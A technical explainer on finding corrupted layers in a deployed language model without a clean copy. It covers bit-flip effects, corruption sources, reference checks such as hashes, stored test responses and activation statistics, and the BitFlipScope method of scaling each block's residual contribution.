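# Locating corrupted layers in a deployed neural network without a clean copy, by scaling residual contributions

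## How stored weights get corrupted, and why residual blocks can be tested one at a time

A trained neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which hold everything it learned in training. A large language model has billions of them. Sometimes a few weights change after training because a memory chip fails, a conversion script has a bug, or somebody tampers with the machine. The software that runs the network usually continues without an error message, but the answers get worse. An operator who kept a trusted copy of the weights can compare the two versions and restore whatever differs, but an operator without one has to find the damage using only the damaged network.

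One way to find the damage without a clean copy is to slightly strengthen and weaken each of the network's blocks, one at a time, and measure how prediction quality changes. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes the main published version of this test for language models. The paper calls the test self-referential because the damaged model serves as its own baseline.

### Weights, blocks and loss

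A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by matrices of weights and applies simple nonlinear functions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that the stack consists of a few dozen blocks of the same design. A block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. If $h$ is the vector that enters a block, the block's output is

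$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \mathrm{ATTN}(h) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(h + \mathrm{ATTN}(h)\big).$$

(Real blocks also rescale the vector before each sublayer; the equation leaves that out.) The important feature is the bare $h$ at the front. The block does not replace its input. It computes something, adds it on, and passes the sum to the next block. The added part is the block's residual contribution, $F(h)$, so that $h_{\text{next}} = h + F(h)$, and the route by which $h$ travels past the sublayers untouched is the skip connection. Writing $h_i$ for the output of block $i$, a model with $L$ blocks ends with

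$$h_L = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_1) + \dots + F_L(h_{L-1}),$$

which is a running total with one term for each block.

To tell whether the model predicts well or badly, Karamat and colleagues use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Averaged over $N$ test questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, it is

$$\text{Loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

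The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, 1.39 when the probability is 0.25, and 6.9 when it is 0.001. Loss reveals much smaller disturbances than accuracy does, because it responds to any shift in confidence, while accuracy changes only when the model's top choice changes. Many studies of damaged models report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the loss on ordinary text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from 100 equally likely ones.

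### What one flipped bit does

Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits. The smallest possible corruption is a single flipped bit, and its effect depends on the number format and which bit flips.

Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that together encode a whole number $e$, and seven fraction bits $m$. The stored value is

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times 1.m.$$

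Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) worked out in *RangeGuard* how flipping each bit changes the stored value. A sign flip turns $x$ into $-x$. A flip in the fraction changes the value by at most half. A flip of the exponent bit worth $2^p$ multiplies or divides the value by $2^{2^p}$, which for the top bit ($p = 7$) is $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

Take a weight of 0.02, an ordinary size for a trained network. Its stored exponent is 121, in binary 01111001. Applying the formula to each bit in turn gives these results:

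| Bit that flips | Change | New value (was 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 → 1 | −0.02 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 0 → 1 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 1 → 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bits worth 32, 16 and 8 | 1 → 0 | between 5 × 10⁻¹² and 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0 → 1 | 0.32 |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 0 → 1 | 0.08 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.01 |
| Any of the seven fraction bits | either | between 0.016 and 0.028 |

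Fifteen of the sixteen flips leave a number that could plausibly be a weight, but flipping the top exponent bit leaves one dozens of orders of magnitude larger than anything else in the network. That bit is 0 in every bfloat16 weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, so almost every weight in a trained model is one flip away from such a value (or, for magnitudes from 1 up to 2, from infinity or an undefined result). Faults in arithmetic follow a similar pattern. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into the bfloat16 calculations of a small model during training, and only those in exponent bits had a measurable effect.

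The other common format is int8, which operators use to shrink a model. Each weight becomes a whole number $q$ between −128 and 127, and the software multiplies it by a scale $\Delta$ to recover an approximate weight. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give the standard encoding, two's complement, in which the top bit counts negatively:

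$$q = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0.$$

The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the top bit changes it to 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, a change of 128 steps. In the scheme Wang and colleagues use, the step size $\Delta$ is the largest weight in the matrix divided by 127. If that largest weight is 0.508, one step is 0.004, and the flip turns a weight of 0.02 into −0.492. That is a serious error for one weight, but no single flip can change an int8 weight by much more than the size of the largest weight in the matrix.

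Karamat and colleagues ran their experiments on an 8-bit model because, they reasoned, each flip causes a larger deviation when weights have fewer bits. That may be true of a typical flip, since nearly half the bits of a bfloat16 number are fraction bits that hardly matter, but it is not true of the worst flip. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built a tool for injecting faults into running language models and ranked number formats by how well models recover from a flip. Quantized integers ranked first and bfloat16 last.

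### Why most flips do little and a few ruin a model

Huang and colleagues flipped single bits at random positions in three language models running in float16 (another 16-bit format, with a smaller exponent) and tested them on thirteen tasks. Averaged over the three models, a flip in a stored weight lowered accuracy by at most about five points on any task, and often by less than one. These averages don't show how much the effect varies between flips. When they fixed the bit position and put the fault in the model's intermediate values rather than its weights, one model scored 62.8% on a yes-or-no reading test with flips in the top exponent bit, and above 80% with flips in any other position.

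Ko and colleagues' experiments with bfloat16 fit the same account. They flipped random bits in Llama 3.1 8B and saw noticeable degradation at an error rate of one bit in ten billion. At one in a billion, performance fell to the level of guessing in every trial. The model's eight billion 16-bit weights contain 128 billion bits, so these rates correspond to about 13 and 130 flips, counting only the weights. On average, one flip in sixteen hits a top exponent bit, so we would expect 0.8 such hits at the lower rate and 8 at the higher. If one hit on a top exponent bit ruins the model and other flips mostly do not, the results should look roughly like theirs. This would also explain much of the gap they report between language models and ResNet-50, an image classifier that withstood error rates a hundred or more times higher. ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights, some 300 times fewer than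 Llama, so it takes far fewer hits at any given rate. Ko and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that attention and skip connections make transformers fragile.

No bit position in int8 is catastrophic by itself, but a few particular flips can still make a model collapse. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 random trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, flipping three bits in every ten thousand, which works out to well over 100,000 flips per trial. Most trials stayed close to normal perplexity, but 26 of them (5.2%) went above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. They then narrowed down the flips in representative bad trials to single bits that could cause the collapse alone. The flips they traced all affected weights that multiply one component of the incoming vector, number 706. Its magnitude reached about 6, while its neighbours stayed mostly between −0.2 and 0.2.

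A layer's output is a sum of products $x_j W_{jk}$, so an error $\Delta W_{jk}$ in one weight produces an error $x_j \Delta W_{jk}$ in the output. The same flip therefore causes an output error 30 times larger where $x_j$ is 6 than where it is 0.2. Transformers tend to have a few unusually large activation components, and a random flip rarely hits a weight that multiplies one. The tracing covers a handful of trials on one small model, which is enough to show that this amplification happens but not how often it is the cause of harm.

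The location of the dangerous bits also varies between models. Wang and colleagues tested single bit flips that search methods had selected as likely to be harmful. With one method, 61 of the 64 flips chosen for Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity above 1,000, while all 64 chosen for Gemma-2-2B left its perplexity below 100. Nobody can therefore look up in advance where in a given model a serious fault will be.

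### Where the damage comes from

Memory errors are the most familiar source of corrupted weights. Server memory normally has error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that in the common version let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Larger faults can exceed what it can repair. Ko and colleagues describe how one defective driver circuit in the stacked memory of recent GPUs can corrupt 32 bits at once. They also cite a 54-day training run of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs in which Meta attributed 72 unexpected interruptions to uncorrectable memory errors, an average of one every 18 hours. The hardware detected those errors, and the job stopped. A model is silently damaged only when no check catches the error, which is more likely on hardware without error correction. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, note that old or resource-constrained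 hardware often has none. Karamat and colleagues expect small devices at the edge of a network to be among the places where no clean copy of the model exists.

Bugs in file handling can corrupt weights without any hardware fault. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a case in a system that runs and trains language models on the neural processor in Apple's chips. When the layout of the saved weights did not match the format required for the processor's weight files, the file writer produced corrupted data, and the weights "loaded without error but contained garbage values". The paper also reports that a program loads garbage if it measures the data's position from the start of the file instead of from an internal header. Kumaresan's fix included a check for infinite and undefined values after loading, which would catch some of this damage but miss wrong numbers of a reasonable size. Unlike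 a bit flip, a conversion bug can corrupt a whole matrix or every matrix in the file.

The third source of corruption is tampering. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which lets one user of a shared machine alter another's data. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show this on a GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. Their paper, *GPUHammer*, reports only eight flips across the four memory banks they targeted, but one was enough to reduce an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, that flip altered the exponent of a weight, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Turning on ECC stopped the attack but reduced speed by up to 10%. In August 2026 OSG (2026), a body that coordinates shared research computing, warned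 its members of a newer attack that defeats ECC on four models of workstation GPU by flipping several bits at once.

All three kinds of damage are in the stored weights. A processor can also get a calculation wrong while every weight is intact, and the two faults can look the same to a user. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines silent data corruption as hardware producing incorrect computations without explicit failure signals, and Meta (2025) reports a frequency of about one device in a thousand. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of fault. A one-off computing error disturbs a single pass through the model, and if the current token still comes out right, the rest of the text usually does too, whereas a corrupted weight is used in every later pass. On a programming test where the undamaged models averaged 42.4%, computing errors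 while the model was reading the prompt lowered the score to 40.2%, and weight errors lowered it to 38.2%.

An operator can distinguish corrupted weights from a defective processor by running the same weights on another machine. Corrupted weights give bad answers on any machine that loads them, while a defective processor may repeat its errors, but only on its own machine. If the errors disappear on the other machine, there is no damaged block to find.

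### Why a block can be switched off

Suppose that every corrupted weight sits in block 9. Those weights can affect the model's output only through that block's residual contribution, $F_9$. Now multiply the contribution by a scaling factor $\alpha$:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \alpha F(h).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the block works normally, and at $\alpha = 0$ its input passes through unchanged. If $\alpha = 0$ for the corrupted block 9 and the block's output is finite, the damaged model computes exactly what the healthy model would compute with its own block 9 switched off. This removes all the effects of the corruption, but the model also loses what block 9 did before it was corrupted. Switching off any other block leaves the corruption in place and removes that block's useful contribution. Values of $\alpha$ slightly above or below 1 strengthen or weaken the corrupted contribution without removing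 it.

This method would be useless if losing any block made a network fail, as happens in older designs. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted one layer at a time from trained image classifiers, without retraining. They first tested a 15-layer VGG network, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance. They then tested a 110-layer residual network grouped into 54 blocks, each with a skip connection. Deleting a block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. A larger residual network trained on ImageNet photos gave similar results.

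Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting routes. The signal can go through each block's computation or skip it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ routes from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. VGG has only one route, so deleting a layer breaks the network. When Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks from the residual network, the error rose smoothly and was still around 0.2 with 10 of the 54 gone. The routes are not separate, because each block computes a nonlinear function of everything that has reached it, so the count is more useful as an illustration than for predicting how much a deletion will hurt performance. The deletions are still solid evidence that a trained residual network can run with a block missing, at least for image models of that period.

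Transformers have the same additive structure, and there is some direct evidence that it helps them too. When Huang and colleagues injected computing errors into different blocks of three language models, accuracy held steady for faults in early and middle blocks but dropped for faults in the last three or four. They attribute this to later blocks, whose nonlinear functions and skip connections partly correct errors from earlier ones. But Ko and colleagues observe that a skip connection also preserves a large corrupted value and carries it to every later block. A large enough error in block 9 will therefore disturb all the blocks after it, and we can't tell from the disturbance alone where it began. Scaling a block's contribution acts on the error at its source, before it spreads. However, how much a healthy transformer depends on each block varies more than the 2016 results might suggest,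 and this variation can produce false alarms.

### The task

In Karamat and colleagues' experiments, a single flipped bit cut Llama 3.2 3B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 61% to 3.2%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the damaged model probably failed to give a valid answer letter most of the time. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure after many of their single-bit flips, when the model's most likely output was often a line break or a blank. Damage on that scale can be detected without a special test, but it is harder to locate because the output depends on the whole stack, and the bad answers look the same whichever block is at fault.

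The operator has the damaged model and a modest set of test questions with known answers, but not the original weights, their checksums, or any record of how the healthy model behaved. They can run the model as often as needed and set $\alpha$ for any block. The goal is to identify which block holds the corrupted weights.

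## Checking whether anything can serve as a reference

Before scaling any blocks, the operator should check for a clean reference, meaning any trusted record of the undamaged model. Using one gives a more certain answer than scaling and usually takes less work. The record need not be a full copy, since a few kilobytes saved before the damage can be enough to identify the damaged matrix.

The table lists the options in the order they are worth trying. A tensor here is one array of weights, such as a matrix, and a transformer block has about seven large tensors.

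| Reference | What somebody must have saved | What it detects | How finely it locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the weights | The copy, or a place to download it | Any changed bit | The exact bit |
| Hashes | 32 bytes per tensor | Any changed bit | The tensor |
| Response to a fixed input | Under 1 KB, or more to cover every layer | Most flips, including nearly all that matter | The layer, if each layer's output is on record |
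| Statistics of normal activations | Nothing in some image models; about a megabyte for a language model | Damage that shifts typical values | The layer, less reliably |

### A second copy of the weights

If the model is public, the operator can download it again and compare the two versions byte by byte. Every difference is a changed weight, and the two values show which bits flipped. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how well an AI agent can diagnose damaged vision models without the originals in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* They advise anyone who has the original to compare with it first, because this locates most conversion errors directly.

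Another running copy of the same model can also serve as a reference. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that keeps several replicas of a model synchronized and periodically checks that their weights are identical. With two replicas, a mismatch shows that one is damaged but not which one. A third replica usually identifies the damaged one, unless two of them loaded the same bad file.

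Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing and replacing all the weights is often infeasible for large models. Storage and network speeds limit how fast data can move, some systems save checkpoints as a series of partial updates, and the saved checkpoint may itself be corrupt. The 8-bit model in their own experiments takes up about 3 GB, which a server can read in seconds, but transfer speed is a serious problem for a model a hundred times larger or a device on a slow connection.

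A clean file also does not guarantee clean weights in memory. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a loading bug in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose feed-forward layers consist of 32 parallel units called experts. While converting the file to another number format, the loader transposed one matrix in every expert, swapping its rows and columns. The matrices were square, so no shape check failed. Training from these weights started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 after a correct load. Downloading the file again would not have helped, because the same code would have repeated the mistake. The comparison has to be between the weights in memory and weights loaded by different code.

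In the same case, someone who knew that the model's loss should be 1.48 could tell immediately that something was wrong, but not where.

### Hashes

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the input produces a very different hash. An operator who saved hashes of the healthy weights can later hash the deployed weights and look for mismatches.

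The less data each hash covers, the more precisely a mismatch locates the damage. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model on machines around the world, each worker computed one hash for the whole downloaded model and compared it with the trainers' hash. If the two differed, the worker discarded the download and tried the next version. One hash was enough because nobody needed to know which part was wrong. The experiments in *ASCENT* (2026) used one hash per file and did not load a model if any hash failed to match. One model, Qwen3-8B, comes as five files totalling 16.4 GB, so a mismatch in one file narrows the location of the damage to about 3 GB.

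Hashing each tensor separately is much more useful and takes almost no storage. Karamat and colleagues give the example of a transformer with 16 blocks of seven tensors, 112 in all. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 3,584 bytes, while the model takes up 1.88 GB at one byte per weight, about half a million times as much. A mismatch shows which tensor has changed, and therefore which block and sublayer. Each tensor has about 16.8 million weights. If each is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, hashing every row would take 14.7 MB, still under 1% of the model's size, and would locate damage to within a row of 4,096 weights.

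The hashes must be computed from the weights in the form the model runs. Converting a model from bfloat16 to int8 changes every byte, so hashes of the original file can't be used to check the converted weights. If tampering is a concern, the operator should keep the hashes on another machine, since somebody who can alter the weights may be able to alter a list stored beside them.

A matching hash shows only that the data has not changed since somebody computed the hash, so a hash computed after the damage will match the damaged data. A similar problem occurred with Pythia, a family of language models for which EleutherAI published checkpoints from many stages of training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, hashed the checkpoints before using them and required all the hashes in a series to differ, since training keeps changing the weights. The Pythia-2.8B series failed because files labelled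 as different stages of training contained identical weights. Checking the file sizes, or whether the files loaded, could not have revealed this.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post, traces five generations of uploads of this model and finds faults in the last three. In the third generation, every checkpoint was a copy of the final checkpoint from an earlier generation. In the fifth, some files were identical at every stage of training, and others were copied from a sister model's checkpoints at the same stages. EleutherAI has since been fixing the files.

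The hosting site gives a SHA-256 for large weight files, as EleutherAI's page for Pythia-2.8B shows, but that hash only identifies the uploaded file, so a perfect download of a mislabelled checkpoint passes the check. Xun found the mislabelling by comparing the files with one another, which needed no earlier record but worked only because the files were supposed to differ. For a single deployed model, the safe time to compute hashes is just after loading it and confirming that it performs as expected.

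### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Some systems use algorithm-based fault tolerance to check their matrix multiplications as they run. A clean record from these checks is not evidence that the weights are intact.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $A$ by its weights $W$ to get $Y = AW$. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, the software adds up the rows of $A$, multiplies the total by $W$, and compares the result with the total of the rows of $Y$. Writing $\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ for a row of ones, which adds up the rows of whatever it multiplies, the check is

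$$(\mathbf{1}^{\top} A)\,W = \mathbf{1}^{\top}(AW).$$

This is true for any matrix $W$, including a corrupted one. If the stored weights have become $W + \Delta W$, both sides change by the same amount, $\mathbf{1}^{\top} A\,\Delta W$, and the check still passes. It can therefore detect errors in the multiplication, but not in the stored weights.

A small example shows this, and also how to fix it. It uses a variant of the check that adds up each row of the weights instead. Take the input $(1, 2)$ and the weights

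$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is $(7, 9)$, which adds up to 16. The rows of $W$ add up to 4 and 6, and $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 6$ is also 16. If corruption changes the 4 in the corner to 20, the output becomes $(7, 41)$, which adds up to 48. The rows of the current weights now add up to 4 and 22, and $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 22$ is also 48, so the check passes. But if the operator had saved the original row sums, 4 and 6, the expected total would still be 16 and the check would fail.

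Row sums are therefore a reference only if they were saved from clean weights. The classical scheme, as *ReaLM* (2025) describes it, attaches a set of such sums to the weight matrix, so what the check can detect depends on when the software computes them. When a single weight is bad, the changed row sum identifies its row, and if the operator also saved column sums, the changed column sum identifies its column.

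Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, tested the variant from the example on bfloat16 multiplications, computing the sums from the current matrices and flipping bits only in the outputs. The method is meant to catch such faults, but it detected 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, and this difference hides small errors.

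### A stored test response

An operator can also save what the healthy model computes for one fixed input. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) built a detector this way in *LM-Fix*. While the model is healthy, their software runs a fixed sequence of tokens through it and saves the numbers in the final layer's output before the model chooses a next token. They report that the saved numbers take up less than 1 KB. Later the software runs the same sequence again and reports a fault if any number differs.

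They tested ten models with 500,000 random single-bit flips each. The share of flips detected depended heavily on the length of the sequence:

| Model | 1 token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Added running time at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit floating point | 8.1% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, int8 | 34.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
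| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% |

The added running time is for a check after every prompt, and checking every few minutes adds much less. A longer sequence probably helps because each token puts different values through the weights, which makes a small error more likely to show up after rounding. The undetected flips were mostly in the lowest-order bits and made no meaningful difference to perplexity, so missing them hardly matters to someone investigating a model that has visibly got worse.

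LM-Fix locates the damage by comparing each layer's output with a saved output for that layer. If the test input passes through the whole stack, only the earliest mismatch is reliable evidence of damage, since later layers may differ only because they received a corrupted input. To find the weights responsible, LM-Fix checks which components of the faulty layer's output changed, which gives the columns, then repeats the test with the matrix rotated by 90 degrees, which gives the rows. The suspect weights are where these rows and columns intersect.

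The method can also recover the original values. A layer's output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so with enough saved outputs, solving a set of linear equations gives the damaged weights. Tahmasivand and colleagues treat each weight's bits as an integer to avoid rounding, and save enough data to restore up to 50 weights per layer. This data takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, far more than the detector alone.

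Karamat and colleagues object that an attacker could evade a single fixed test sequence by choosing flips that do not affect it. Keeping several secret sequences would make that harder. A more common problem is that the comparison requires an exact match, and different hardware or software may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently, even when the weights are intact. Khosla ran 44 common operations repeatedly on one GPU and got identical bits every time, but warned against assuming the same of any other combination of hardware and software. A stored response is therefore safest to use on the system that produced it. After an upgrade, the operator should check the weights another way, such as with hashes, and record a new response.

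### Comparing hidden states with a clean model

Karamat and colleagues' BitFlipScope has a second mode, which they call differential, for operators who do have a clean model to run. It feeds the same inputs to the clean and the damaged model and compares their hidden states, the vectors that pass from block to block. If $h_\ell^{\text{clean}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{faulty}}$ are the two vectors at block $\ell$, their divergence is

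$$c_\ell = 1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}},\, h_\ell^{\text{faulty}}\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so $c_\ell$ is close to 0 until the damage enters.

Since the skip connections carry an error into every later block, the method looks for where the divergence starts. Rounding can produce tiny differences even between two clean runs, so the method first measures those differences and sets a threshold above 99.9% of them. The first block whose divergence exceeds the threshold is the first to be suspected of corruption.

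A second damaged block is harder to detect, because the divergence is already high when the signal reaches it. To find it, Karamat and colleagues look at the change from one block to the next, $c_\ell - c_{\ell-1}$. They argue that an existing error should grow or shrink fairly smoothly, since a healthy block can magnify it only by a limited factor, whereas new damage should cause a jump. They flag jumps that exceed the median change by more than five times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of the changes from their median). Statisticians call this kind of search change-point detection.

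Inside the suspect block, the software then compares the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers and picks the one that diverges most. It hashes the tensors in that sublayer, then compares the mismatched one weight by weight to find the flipped bit. In three examples from Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity was between 0.81 and 0.85 at the damaged block and between 0.38 and 0.59 at the damaged matrix inside it. Karamat and colleagues report success for every matrix type they tried, at four blocks in each of two Llama models.

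They also count the comparisons saved. In the 16-block example, checking every weight takes

$$16 \times 7 \times 16{,}777{,}216 \approx 1.88 \text{ billion}$$

comparisons. The staged search needs 16 comparisons of blocks, 2 of sublayers, 3 hashes and one full tensor, about 16.8 million in total, or 112 times fewer.

This count overstates the saving because it leaves out the work of running the two models, and each run has to read nearly all of that model's weights from memory. If moving data is the bottleneck, as Karamat and colleagues say it often is, running the clean model cancels much of the saving unless the operator recorded its hidden states in advance. Somebody with the 3,584 bytes of tensor hashes would find the same tensor without running either model. The differential mode is more useful when the only reference is a compressed version of the model, because its hashes would never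 match. Karamat and colleagues say their method tolerates such references, although they report results only for a clean copy.

### Statistics inside the model

Some networks contain a record of their normal behaviour. Many image models use BatchNorm layers, which rescale each channel (one component of the layer's output) using its average and variance. During training, each layer keeps running estimates of both, and these remain in the weight file. An operator can run some ordinary images through the model and check whether the measured values still match the stored ones.

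Li and colleagues give a simple way to do this. If $v_{\ell,c}$ is the stored variance of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{v}_{\ell,c}$ is the variance measured now, the layer's deviation is

$$d_\ell = \operatorname*{median}_{c}\,\left|\ln \frac{\hat{v}_{\ell,c}}{v_{\ell,c}}\right|.$$

A channel contributes 0 if its variance is unchanged and 0.69 if its variance has doubled or halved. The fault is at the first layer whose deviation falls outside the range of deviations in the layers before it.

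The median suits the faults in their study, such as matrices stored in the wrong order, which disturb many channels at once. A single bad weight in a convolution, the usual type of layer in these models, directly affects only one output channel. The median over a few hundred channels would barely move until later layers had spread the error. The largest deviation in each layer would be a more sensible measure than the median for finding a bit flip.

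Li and colleagues gave an AI agent damaged and healthy vision models, a few hundred images and up to 50 runs of the model, but no original weights. The agent had to decide whether there was a fault, find it and repair it. On the two kinds of model with usable BatchNorm statistics, it never declared a damaged model healthy, even when the fault lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. On a Vision Transformer, which stores no such statistics, it missed four faults that reduced accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.6 points.

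To find out whether the lack of a reference was the cause, they repeated the Vision Transformer cases in two versions. In one, the agent also received activation statistics recorded from the healthy model on other images. The results for the 12 damaged models were:

| | Without reference statistics | With reference statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged models repaired | 4 | 8 |
| Damaged models declared healthy | 4 | 0 |
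| Median number of runs used | 11 | 6 |

Twelve cases is a small sample, and the agent's results varied between attempts. The drop in missed faults is still fairly convincing, because the agent had also missed four faults in its earlier attempt at the same cases. Detection did not require an agent. A simple script using the same statistics flagged all 12 damaged models, but also one of three healthy ones, and correctly located the fault in four of the six models that had only one.

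Like the Vision Transformer, language models generally rescale each token's vector using that vector's own values and keep no running averages, so the operator has to record the statistics before the model is corrupted. For a model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 components, storing a mean and a variance for each component after each block takes 262,144 numbers, or about 1 MB.

Stored statistics can serve as a reference only if they describe the model that contains them. Li and colleagues also tested an object detector whose frozen BatchNorm statistics did not match its activations, even when it was healthy. Replacing them with freshly measured values cut the healthy model's score from 0.38 to about 0.12. In two cases with one layer's weights reversed, the agent found no break in the statistics and declared the model healthy. In a third, with six reversed layers, it recognised a fault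 but could not locate it. The mismatch is a plausible explanation for these failures, but Li and colleagues did not test it by supplying correct statistics, as they had for the Vision Transformer.

An operator can also destroy this reference by accident. Re-estimating the BatchNorm values on new data is a common remedy for a model that performs badly, but afterwards the stored values agree with the damaged activations. In three cases where Li and colleagues did this on purpose, the agent still found the fault, but it needed 47 or 48 of its 50 runs. It did so by noticing that the pattern of weights in one part of the network was reversed relative to the rest, and a flipped bit leaves no such pattern across a layer.

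### When no reference remains

The original weights are unavailable when the damaged model is the only copy. Besides small devices, Karamat and colleagues mention systems short of memory and models that their operators update in place. If the operator fine-tuned a public model, the public version can still help a little. Its hashes will not match, but fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. In one model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, the convolution weights changed by about 4%, so a scrambled matrix or an enormous weight would stand out, though a small error would not.

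Hashes, sums, test responses and activation statistics can serve as smaller references only if somebody recorded them while the model was known to be healthy. Records made after the damage are useless, and so are records made before the model changed number format. Most language models have no stored statistics. If there is no second replica either, the operator has to find the damaged block from the model's own behaviour.

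## Scaling each block and measuring the change in loss

Without a clean copy, an operator can compare the damaged model with slightly altered versions of itself by changing one block's scaling factor α, running a fixed set of test questions, and recording how much the loss changes. A sweep repeats this for every block and every chosen value of α, and it does not change the stored weights.

### The procedure

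Karamat and colleagues set out the sweep as a short algorithm:

1. Run the test questions with every block at α = 1 and record the average loss. This is the baseline.
2. Set α to 0.6 for the first block only, run the same questions again, and subtract the baseline from the new loss.
3. Do the same with α at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4.
4. Return the block to α = 1 and move on to the next one.
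5. After the last block, add up the sizes of each block's eight loss changes, ignoring their signs.

In symbols, the loss change for block $\ell$ at scaling factor $\alpha$ is

$$\Delta\text{Loss}(\ell,\alpha) = \text{Loss}(\ell,\alpha) - \text{Loss}_{\text{base}},$$

and the total in step 5 is the Block Sensitivity Score,

$$\text{BSS}(\ell) = \sum_{\alpha} \big|\Delta\text{Loss}(\ell,\alpha)\big|.$$

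The block with the highest score is the suspect, provided that its score is far enough above the others to pass a threshold.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong in code. If a block keeps its last value of α, every later measurement will be taken on a model with two or more altered blocks. Rerunning the baseline at the end is a quick check, since its loss should match that of the first baseline run.

There are two ways to apply α, and they give slightly different results. The simpler one scales the block as a whole. A small function takes the block's input and output and returns the input plus α times the change from input to output. This matches the formula $h + \alpha F(h)$ exactly, and the MLP still receives the attention output at full strength. The other scales each sublayer's output separately, so the MLP receives a scaled attention output. *Hopscotch* (2025), a method for compressing language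 models, attaches separate multipliers to the attention and MLP outputs, and using the same α for both would give a sublayer version of the sweep. The two versions agree at α = 0 and α = 1, but the mathematics is cleaner for the sublayer version.

### Choosing the values of α

Karamat and colleagues chose the range from 0.6 to 1.4 after a wider sweep from 0.2 to 1.8 on one block. The loss changed fastest near the middle and flattened at both ends. They explain that below 0.6 the block is already so suppressed that weakening it further makes little difference, while above 1.4 its output already dominates the vector passing through the model, so strengthening it further has little effect.

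Sweeping one block is weak evidence for a range that applies to all of them. The explanation for the upper limit also suggests that this block was atypical. If its contribution dominates the vector at 1.4 times normal strength, it must already be large at normal strength. That is more likely in a damaged block, or one of the first few, than in a healthy block in the middle of the stack. An operator could repeat the wide sweep on three or four blocks at different depths, which adds only a few dozen runs.

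Rounding also distorts the effect of very small changes to α. Many models store the vectors that pass between blocks in bfloat16, where neighbouring values are between 0.4% and 0.8% apart. Suppose a block's contribution is 2% of the size of its input. Scaling the contribution by 1.1 changes the sum by 0.2%, which is less than one rounding step, so many components will not change and others will jump by a full step. The effect should still be measurable on average over thousands of components and many questions, but with added noise. Setting α to 0.6 or 1.4 changes the sum by four times as much.

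The eight values are also symmetrical about 1, so for each value that strengthens a block's contribution, another weakens it by the same amount. Karamat and colleagues' score does not use this symmetry, but one could use it to separate two kinds of response that the score combines.

### Choosing the test data

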